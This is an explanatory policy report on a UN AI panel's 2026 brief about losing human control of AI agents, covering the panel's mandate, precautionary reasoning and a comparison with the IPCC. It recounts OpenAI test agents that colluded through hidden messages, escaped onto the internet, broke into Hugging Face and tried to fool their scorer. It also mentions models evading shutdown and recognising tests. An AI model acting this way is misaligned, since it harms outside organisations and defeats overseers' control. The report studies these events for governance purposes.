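# International coordination and funding for AI safety in the UN AI panel's September 2026 brief

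## What is the UN's AI panel, and what did it publish in September 2026?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to assess the capabilities, benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. It synthesizes existing research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate, but does not make or enforce rules. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, which examines whether humans can keep control of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with little human supervision. The panel wrote the brief because agents that OpenAI was testing between May and July had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

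The UN's news service presented the brief as a call for safeguards to change, in a story that Global Issues ran as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). On its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead describes reviewing options "rather than issuing recommendations". Whether the panel could have issued a call depends on the terms on which the General Assembly set it up.

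### Origins and mandate

The idea for the panel goes back to October 2023, when the UN formed a temporary group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to work out how countries might govern AI together. Its members saw a gap in knowledge between the companies that build advanced AI and everyone else, as well as a gap in representation. The group's report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none.

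They proposed several new institutions, including a global fund for AI and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Two of the proposals led to the bodies described here. One was a scientific panel, and they cited the IPCC and the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation as precedents. The other was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could discuss the panel's reports. They wanted the panel to write an annual survey, quarterly digests on AI and development, and occasional reports on emerging issues, especially new risks. The September brief is in effect one of those occasional reports.

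Governments took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of a larger declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact left the details open. The Assembly settled them in resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

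That resolution created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. The advisory body had proposed that the Dialogue meet twice a year and that governments use it to tell one another about serious AI incidents. The Assembly reduced the meetings to one a year, and the resolution doesn't mention sharing incidents.

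The resolution also limits what the panel can publish. The panel must synthesise and analyse existing research, so its conclusions can be no better than the studies and company disclosures available to it. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the panel may inform policy but not tell governments which policy to adopt. Both the panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so the panel can examine an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers during a test, but not an army's use of the same agent.

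The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, in 2027.

### The members and their independence

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to recruit the panel's 40 members through an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* lists the three UN bodies that then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres put forward his list in early February 2026, and the General Assembly voted to appoint everyone on it. Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* from IISD,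 a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

The Assembly had ruled out UN employees and capped each nationality and each employer at two members. The resulting panel has 19 women and 21 men, and its membership reflects the geographic spread of UN member states much more than that of the AI industry. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, have two members each, while Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each.

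Most of the panel's 40 members work at universities. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, but nobody from OpenAI, the company at the centre of the September brief. All members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, both as candidates and afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* urged going further, with itemised disclosures for each member and a published account of how the panel reaches conclusions when its members disagree.

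The resolution requires two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero. He received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

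A secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, handles logistics and provides other support at the panel's request. It does not direct the scientific work. The UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, so it is accurate to attribute them to the panel but not to the UN itself.

### Annual reports, briefs and the preliminary report

The panel publishes an annual report, which covers the whole field and goes to the Global Dialogue. It also publishes thematic briefs on single subjects whenever it thinks they are necessary. The panel produces briefs more quickly, so they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Even the annual reports are quick compared with those of the IPCC, whose assessment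 cycles last six to seven years and leave room for extensive review of drafts.

The panel published its first broad assessment on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, and called it preliminary. In a press release that day, it promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The Dialogue will receive that report when it meets in New York that May.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and a growing record of cases in which they had not, including laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders have difficulty getting evidence about such behaviour because developers largely design the safety tests for their own models,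 government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share, and some models can apparently recognise a test.

Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act on it. The panel counted dozens of governance instruments already in use but found them fragmented, sometimes contradictory and rarely checked for their real-world effect. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel did not consider the fragmentation permanent and said countries could still agree on shared standards of evidence and coordinate their oversight.

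### The brief of 21 September

That report covered topics ranging from crop forecasting to children's rights, while the brief examines only the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. It draws on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research. The panel released the brief as world leaders were gathering in New York to address the General Assembly during its High-Level Week.

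The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", so its wording may still change. The panel promised to post updates at the same address and list earlier versions below them. At the end of September the page still offered only the 21 September text, and critics linked to that version on 6 October.

In its preliminary report, the panel defined an AI agent as a computer system that can "plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" with the tools it has. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can run software, search a network or send messages until it has finished a job.

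An AI system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions of the people responsible for it, or with the limits they have set. Training can cause this unintentionally. Developers reward a system for some measurable result, and the system learns to get the reward in a way they did not foresee. Researchers call this reward hacking when the system exploits a loophole in the task, and reward tampering when it interferes with the scoring itself.

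Finally, loss of control means that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Control must be reliable under this definition, so people who stop an agent once still lack it if they have no good reason to expect they could do so again.

From this, the panel concludes that people's success in halting this incident gives no assurance that humans can keep AI agents under control today, let alone more capable ones. This is its main finding, and it comes first in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In the release, Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system under three conditions: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

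This finding is only that there is no assurance the systems will stay controllable. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will remain under control.

In the same press release, the panel offered two readings of the incident. The obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are falling behind. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that the way developers now train agents enables them to form their own goals, "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they are doing. If so, safeguards that work now might fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel meant this when it wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The UN's news service changed that line into a claim about unravelling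 "firewalls".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the more serious reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, and that the company is responsible for the failure. They write that a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route when agents have a fixed goal, the legitimate ways of reaching it are removed, and few norms are enforced.

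The two accounts are compatible, because a company can be careless and its agents misaligned at the same time. OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and that conflict with its intentions is enough to make them misaligned in the panel's sense. Tucker and colleagues' actual dispute is over who should answer for the behaviour, and whether the remedy is better engineering or legal liability.

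Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about language. The panel notes in the brief that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and imply no humanlike mind. Yet they point out that the brief also describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. "Knowingly", in the press release, is open to the same objection. The record can show that an agent was given a safety instruction and broke it, but saying it did so knowingly assumes that its written reasoning faithfully reports why it acted. In its preliminary report, the panel itself had treated that faithfulness as something still to be secured.

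Whatever the agents' motives, which are disputed, they got from one company's test into another company's systems. The panel observes that such failures can also cross national borders, and it raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, not just corporate governance.

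## Did the panel recommend anything, and how much weight does its word carry?

The panel made no formal recommendations in the brief. But according to one detailed press account, it wrote that the world needs to give more attention and resources to the emerging risks of advanced AI, and to coordinate more closely on safety and accountability, whatever laws each country chooses. That gives governments a general direction but no specific measure, budget or institution. The same account reports the panel's argument that the world can strengthen safeguards before incidents are fully explained.

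Both statements are judgements about what people ought to do, which research findings alone cannot settle. Their weight depends on how strong the argument behind them is and how far governments can trust the 40 people who made it.

### The wording on resources and coordination

The press account is Sina's *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026), which the Chinese portal took from the technology site IT Home on the day the brief came out. The headline attributes to the UN the view that countries should control AI agents before the risks are fully clear. The sentence about attention, resources and coordination is a Chinese paraphrase of an English document, without quotation marks. A journalist could easily have turned a softer remark, such as that more resources would help, into a statement of need. The item is reasonable evidence that the panel raised the subject, but weak evidence of how strongly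 it did so.

The panel's own summaries are more cautious. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), contains nothing about funding. It comes closest to calling for coordination when it suggests that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds on its web page for the brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a reason for countries to share information, but the panel does not state this conclusion.

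A passage on legal liability, which Tucker and colleagues quote in their critique, shows how the panel handles a policy option. The panel describes civil liability as "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". It then lists the difficulties of applying liability to advanced AI: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to cover. It also discusses how liability and insurance could give companies an incentive to prevent harm. A government that read the passage could reasonably decide for or against using liability.

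The panel comes closer to giving advice when it discusses technical safeguards. It notes that neither alignment (training a system to pursue the goals people intend) nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, and it gives this as a reason for "defence in depth", or using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. But endorsing this approach is easier than specifying which layers a company must have.

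News organisations mostly used stronger verbs. The UN News story that Global Issues carried included a call for safeguards to change. This probably comes from the press release, in which one member, the AI engineering expert Qinghua Lu, said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". *UN Panel Urges Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Evolve* (2026), an AI-assisted item from the Florida radio station 100.7 WFLA, added that experts were urging international cooperation and new governance measures. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, was closer to the original. It said the panel had "warned", which is accurate, and kept the "may be" in the line about collective security.

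Much the same had happened to the preliminary report in July. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reported the panel as saying that "the moment to act is now". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treated a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the panel's own proposal for addressing the concentration of AI in a few hands. The UN's earlier advisory body had proposed a global fund in 2024, so the panel may have discussed the idea without endorsing it.

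### The panel, its members and the Secretary-General

Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so what one of them says in an interview does not commit the other 39. It is less clear whether the quotations in the press release represent the panel's view, because the panel chose to publish them but attributed them to individuals. Lu's is the release's most direct statement about what should happen next. Bengio, addressing the cause, says that because other researchers have also observed misaligned goals, the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". He does not say how developers should train them instead.

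Bengio co-chairs the panel, so it is easy to confuse his views with the panel's. He was at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the brief came out. In February, he had compared AI with climate science at a discussion where Guterres announced the members' confirmation. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* summarises his argument that policymakers should pay attention to catastrophic outcomes even when they are uncertain. This was only Bengio's argument in February, and the panel adopted similar reasoning in September.

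Guterres can tell governments what to do, because the panel's non-prescriptive rule does not bind him. On 1 July, almost twelve weeks before the brief, he introduced the preliminary report and said "Do not wait". He calls this "my message to governments" in the text of his remarks, the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). His reason was political. He argued that governments and the public lose influence over AI's course the longer countries put off agreeing on common rules. The event kept his role separate from the panel's, since he was due to speak briefly and leave before the co-chairs presented their findings, according to a United Nations transcript.

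Guterres made another appeal in the week before the brief. Sina reports that he asked governments to work together on the threats from AI and warned against a race to lower safety standards. Readers who saw the appeal and the brief in the same news item could easily have taken them for one statement.

| Who spoke | What they said about acting | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The panel, in the brief | The world needs more attention, resources and coordination, and need not wait for full scientific understanding (as Sina reports it) | General statements, alongside a review of options |
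| The panel, in its press release | Safeguards are falling behind, and AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security | Summary of findings, with nothing on funding |
| Individual members | Lu: adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones. Bengio: current training raises serious questions | Quotations under their own names |
| Guterres | "Do not wait" | Political appeal, made on 1 July about the preliminary report |

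### The precautionary principle

The panel's argument for acting early rests on the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 15 applies the rule to "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. Ministers from countries around the North Sea had already adopted a precautionary approach to marine pollution in 1987, although Sina describes the declaration as the principle's first written form.

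Principle 15 only rules out unfinished science as an excuse for delay. A government may still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work, and each state applies the principle according to its capabilities.

In Sina's account, the panel considers loss of control to be exactly the kind of problem that the principle addresses. The argument has four steps:

1. Losing control of advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm that nobody could undo.
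2. Scientists cannot say how likely this is.
3. When harm could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against it.
4. Governments and developers therefore need not wait for a full explanation of incidents like this one before they strengthen safeguards.

The first step goes well beyond what happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where people stopped the agents and the damage was far from catastrophic. The incident is evidence that agents can pursue a misaligned goal across company boundaries, but the scale of the possible harm is an extrapolation to more capable systems.

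The second step has better support. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the panel reports that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. This disagreement is good evidence for the panel's conclusion that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available".

The third step is a value judgement. Governments accepted it for the environment in 1992, and the panel extends it to AI by analogy. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had described its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Scientists can establish that a harm would be irreversible and that its probability is unknown, but society has to decide how cautious to be about it. The panel could stay within its mandate by writing that governments which accept the principle have reason to apply it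 to AI. Sina's paraphrase is too loose to show whether the panel put it that way.

The conclusion also combines ignorance about how likely a disaster is with ignorance about why agents behave as they do. The second matters more for some safeguards than for others. A company can cut a test system off from the internet without knowing why an agent might try to get out, but it needs some idea of where misaligned goals come from before it can confidently change training to remove them. The precautionary argument is therefore stronger for containment and monitoring than for any particular change to training, the part of the problem that Bengio stresses.

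### Does the principle tell governments what to do?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case against the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He mainly criticized the view that governments should act against any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe, which is a stronger version of the principle than Rio's. Sunstein argued that this version, applied consistently, forbids every option, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks too. In his view, it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

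His argument applies well to AI, because strict limits on AI agents could slow medical research or the work of finding and repairing security flaws. Guterres made a similar point in the speech in which he told governments not to wait, saying that AI, used well, could be "the most powerful engine for development" and help with health, hunger and education. A country that delayed AI out of caution would lose some of those benefits, and people could die as a result.

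Sunstein accepted that weaker versions like Rio's are sensible. But they leave most of the decision open. A government that accepts Principle 15 cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it still has to choose among inspecting laboratories, licensing models, funding research and many other measures, and decide how much each is worth.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which strong precaution is justified. He started from a decision rule called maximin, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is usually far too cautious, since someone who always followed it would never cross a road. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argued that it becomes reasonable under three conditions: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond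 the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. He added that the feared outcome must be a realistic possibility, so that nobody can justify a costly policy just by imagining a disaster.

Suppose a company wants to test an agent's hacking skills. It can use an internet-connected computer and finish a week sooner, or use an isolated one. The worst outcome with the connected computer is that the agent breaks into other organisations' systems, while the worst with the isolated one is more likely to be a late result. If the company cares little about the week, maximin favours isolation, and the company can decide without knowing the probability of a break-out.

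A worldwide halt to the development of AI agents is a much harder case. People would give up large benefits that many care about a great deal, so Gardiner's second condition is in doubt. Experts who think human extinction highly unlikely could also deny that the danger is realistic enough for the rule to apply. On that point the evidence has moved somewhat in the panel's favour. Sina mentions several similar incidents since the first reports of the Hugging Face intrusion, involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, some of them attacks on real-world targets. These incidents make further failures of control realistic, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

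Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning leads to a similar conclusion. A measure that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is one in a million, and a government doesn't need a precise estimate to believe that the chance is higher than that. If the measure instead costs $500 billion, the threshold is one in two, and the lack of a reliable estimate becomes a serious obstacle.

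Sunstein later defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, so his position is closer to Gardiner's than their starting points suggest. Together, their arguments support cheap safeguards now, but neither those arguments nor the panel's appeal to precaution settles whether governments should impose expensive ones.

Tucker and colleagues argue that governments can act without invoking precaution, because liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds and doesn't depend on a contested story about catastrophe. This is persuasive for the damage done to Hugging Face, where there is a victim and a responsible company, and nobody has to estimate the risk of extinction. It works less well for the harms in the panel's argument. Courts usually award compensation after the damage, and a company cannot pay for a loss larger than everything it owns. The threat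 of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but only up to the amount it could lose.

### How the panel compares with the IPCC

The panel's rule against prescribing policy comes almost word for word from the IPCC, which describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The IPCC has still been able to make some very forceful statements, because governments have agreed on climate goals and scientists can work out what each goal requires. In its latest assessment, for example, the IPCC found that all modelled ways of limiting warming to 1.5°C involve rapid and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions this decade, though whether to aim for 1.5°C remains a political choice.

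Unlike the IPCC, the AI panel has no agreed goal to work from. Governments have not agreed on how much risk of losing control of AI they would accept, or on how to measure it. The panel writes that the world needs more resources for AI safety, which leaves open how much more, and what level of safety those resources should achieve. The statement may well be right, but without an agreed target it is an expert opinion about priorities, which is a different kind of claim from the IPCC's.

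The two bodies also differ in who approves the text. The IPCC's members are governments. Scientists write its reports, and experts and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the scientists present to ensure that any new wording matches the underlying report. The delegates accept the much longer full report without negotiating each line.

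This procedure lets governments remove material from a summary. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, they removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group, because some delegations feared the figures could affect climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. But the procedure also makes it difficult for governments to disown a summary, because their own delegates approved it.

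The AI panel, by contrast, doesn't need governments to approve its text. It could therefore publish within weeks of the incident and be blunt about companies, such as OpenAI, that are based in a powerful member state. But because no government has agreed to the text, one that dislikes the brief can dismiss it as the opinion of 40 individuals. Governments can question the panel and give their views when it updates the General Assembly, up to twice a year, but they don't vote on the text. United Nations (2026) has a transcript of one such briefing, held on 19 June.

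The panel's facts call for caution because they rest on less evidence and review than an IPCC report, not because the brief lacked line-by-line approval, which doesn't make the science better. The IPCC's latest report on the physical science of climate change cites more than 14,000 papers and states its findings in standard terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The brief concerns one incident a few months old, and much of the evidence comes from the two companies involved. METR's investigation is an important outside check on the companies' accounts, but the panel did not conduct it.

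The panel can usefully judge whether a study is convincing, but it doesn't repeat the experiments or inspect the companies. UN officials have not always been careful to distinguish this kind of review from verification. In a July UN press release, Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the realities set out in the preliminary report as "independently verified".

### Conflicts of interest and working methods

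Without a government vote, the panel's main claim to authority is its independence. Ahmed (2026) challenged that independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times published four days after the brief. He found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

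The acknowledgement does not by itself mean that anyone broke the rules. The General Assembly required members to disclose conflicts, which presumes some would have them. It would be hard to find 40 leading AI experts who had never taken money from a company or donor with an interest in the subject. The important questions are whether the panel knew about each tie and kept the member concerned out of decisions the tie could affect.

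Jaan Tallinn's publicly known funding shows how such a tie can arise. Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and was among the first backers of LawZero, the organisation that Bengio co-leads. A grant like this gives the recipient no stake in Anthropic. Tallinn has also warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, and has funded research on the danger. If his money influenced anyone, it would more probably make them take loss of control seriously than treat AI companies leniently.

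That possible bias matters for the brief because a reader could plausibly suspect that funding had steered experts towards treating the incident at OpenAI as a problem of misaligned machines. Tucker and colleagues dispute this framing, though their argument does not depend on who paid whom. A reader has little reason to suspect the panel of protecting OpenAI, since it was severe about the incident. Employment is a more immediate tie than philanthropy. The panel that assessed OpenAI's failure includes members from its competitors Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and Sina reports that Google and Meta have had similar incidents.

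Tucker, Dignum and Ericson list the panel's "structural opacity" as the last of their four objections to the brief. They and two co-authors had set out the problem at greater length in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the July report left open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". The panel had named its donors without saying how much each gave, and had not disclosed how it handled members' interests.

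Governments are partly to blame. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should get its rules of procedure. The IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports. The IPCC also took time to develop its rules. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, more than two decades after its founding and a year after an outside review criticised the lack of one.

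The panel could fix much of this without asking governments for anything. It could publish each member's interests, the sums its donors give, and a record of who withdrew from which discussions. It could also report its own disagreements, since a finding supported by all 40 experts would deserve more weight than one supported by 25. In its preliminary report, the panel wrote that its mandate is to document "scientific consensus and disagreements". Yet the September press release does not indicate how many members accept the more serious reading of the incident, in which current training leads agents to form goals of their own.

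These gaps matter more for the panel's claim that AI safety deserves more of the world's money and attention than for its account of the intrusion. Anyone can compare that account with METR's investigation and the companies' disclosures, whoever funds the members. For the claim about money and attention, readers have to rely much more on the members' judgement, and some members could benefit from it because they work in the field that would receive the money.

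## Why would AI safety need countries to act together?

The case for countries acting together rests on three premises. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states two of them on its web page for the brief: AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The third comes from the incident the panel studied, which shows that harm can arise while a company is still developing a system, before rules on released products apply.

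That incident is strong evidence that harm can arise during development, but weaker evidence that such harm crosses national borders, because it happened mainly between two American companies and the most important warning signs were inside one of them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and offline.

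Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Most of the intrusion came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which also gives most of the dates below.

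| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity causes an outage in an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
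| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and publicly admits its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report, and METR publishes a separate investigation |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week after the break-in to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

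The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about the program that scored their tasks, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scoring program lacked the check they were trying to get around, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

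METR's investigation is limited almost entirely to the week from 7 to 13 July, which Fortune (2026) also reports on. It leaves out the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says that the report points out any removal important to its conclusions.

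METR also acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A government that wants an independent account of the incident therefore depends heavily on an investigation that took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models, but that the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions, and that the agents got into five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories. OpenAI says agents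 ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI keeps a running account of such cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it still calls this the most severe one it has identified.

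### Failures that cross borders

The agents crossed company boundaries. They broke into Hugging Face and into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Dubach notes that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

It is unclear whether the incident harmed anyone outside the United States. Xinhua describes both OpenAI and Hugging Face as US companies. OpenAI's timeline mentions that agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. Some of these regions may be outside the United States, but OpenAI doesn't name them, and a server's location abroad is weak evidence that people there were harmed.

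The claim about national borders is therefore an inference, though a good one. The agents tried places where they thought they might find help with their tasks, so a university outside the United States that stored ExploitGym solutions would have been just as natural a target. Hugging Face also supplies models and data to developers around the world. If the agents had tampered with its public models, people in many countries could have downloaded them before anyone noticed.

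Advanced AI capabilities are also spreading. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match its own soon. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported a common view in July that open models were three to six months behind the ones that carried out the attack. Anyone can download an open model, and users can sometimes remove its safeguards, so a similar failure could soon begin in a country with no leading AI company and no agency able to investigate the failure.

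At least one related case occurred outside the United States. According to Porcaro, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had tried to break into the institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task. OpenAI later said that incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. The British case shows that this kind of failure can happen on a government's own computers, but it did not require an agent to cross a national border.

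Even when a failure crosses a border, most countries may have no part in dealing with it. Two governments can handle an intrusion from one country into the other, as they often do with ordinary hacking. The argument for a wider group is stronger for countries with little leverage alone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers (countries with some international influence but less than the United States or China) are stronger working together.

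### Patterns that one country might miss

The incident gives mixed support to the premise that no single organisation or country sees enough. OpenAI already had plenty of evidence, and more data from other countries would not have fixed the problems there. Its staff saw the warning signs in May, and its later review found that cheating and unauthorised messages had grown more common during a training run that produced the model. OpenAI also says its existing monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

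Once the agents had left OpenAI, neither company had all the information. Hugging Face could see an intrusion in its systems, while OpenAI held the records of the agents that had caused it. OpenAI took several days to connect the two.

The British case is better evidence for sharing across countries. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A model at the UK institute also targeted the infrastructure around its test when it faced an impossible task. Similar behaviour in two organisations suggests that agents may generally act this way when they have no legitimate way to succeed, whereas a single case could be an oddity of one company's software. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* mentions a further incident at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

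A simple calculation shows how much sharing could help. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a particular kind of failure occurs ten times a year on average, spread evenly over ten countries, and that investigators need three cases to recognise it as a pattern. Suppose also that the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* cases in a year is

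*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^k / *k*!

For one country, λ is 1. The probabilities of zero, one and two cases are about 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%, which add up to 92%. The country therefore has about an 8% chance of seeing the three cases it needs. The chance that all ten countries fall short is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that at least one of them spots the pattern. If all ten pool their cases, λ is 10 and the chance rises to about 99.7%.

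| Who compares the cases | Average number of cases a year | Chance of recognising the pattern within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 1 | 8% |
| Ten countries working separately, at least one succeeding | 1 each | 57% |
| Five countries sharing | 5 | 88% |
| All ten countries sharing | 10 | 99.7% |

A pool of five countries gets most of the benefit, so sharing can be worthwhile even if not every country joins. The 57% figure overstates how well countries do when working separately, because one that recognises a pattern may not tell the other nine.

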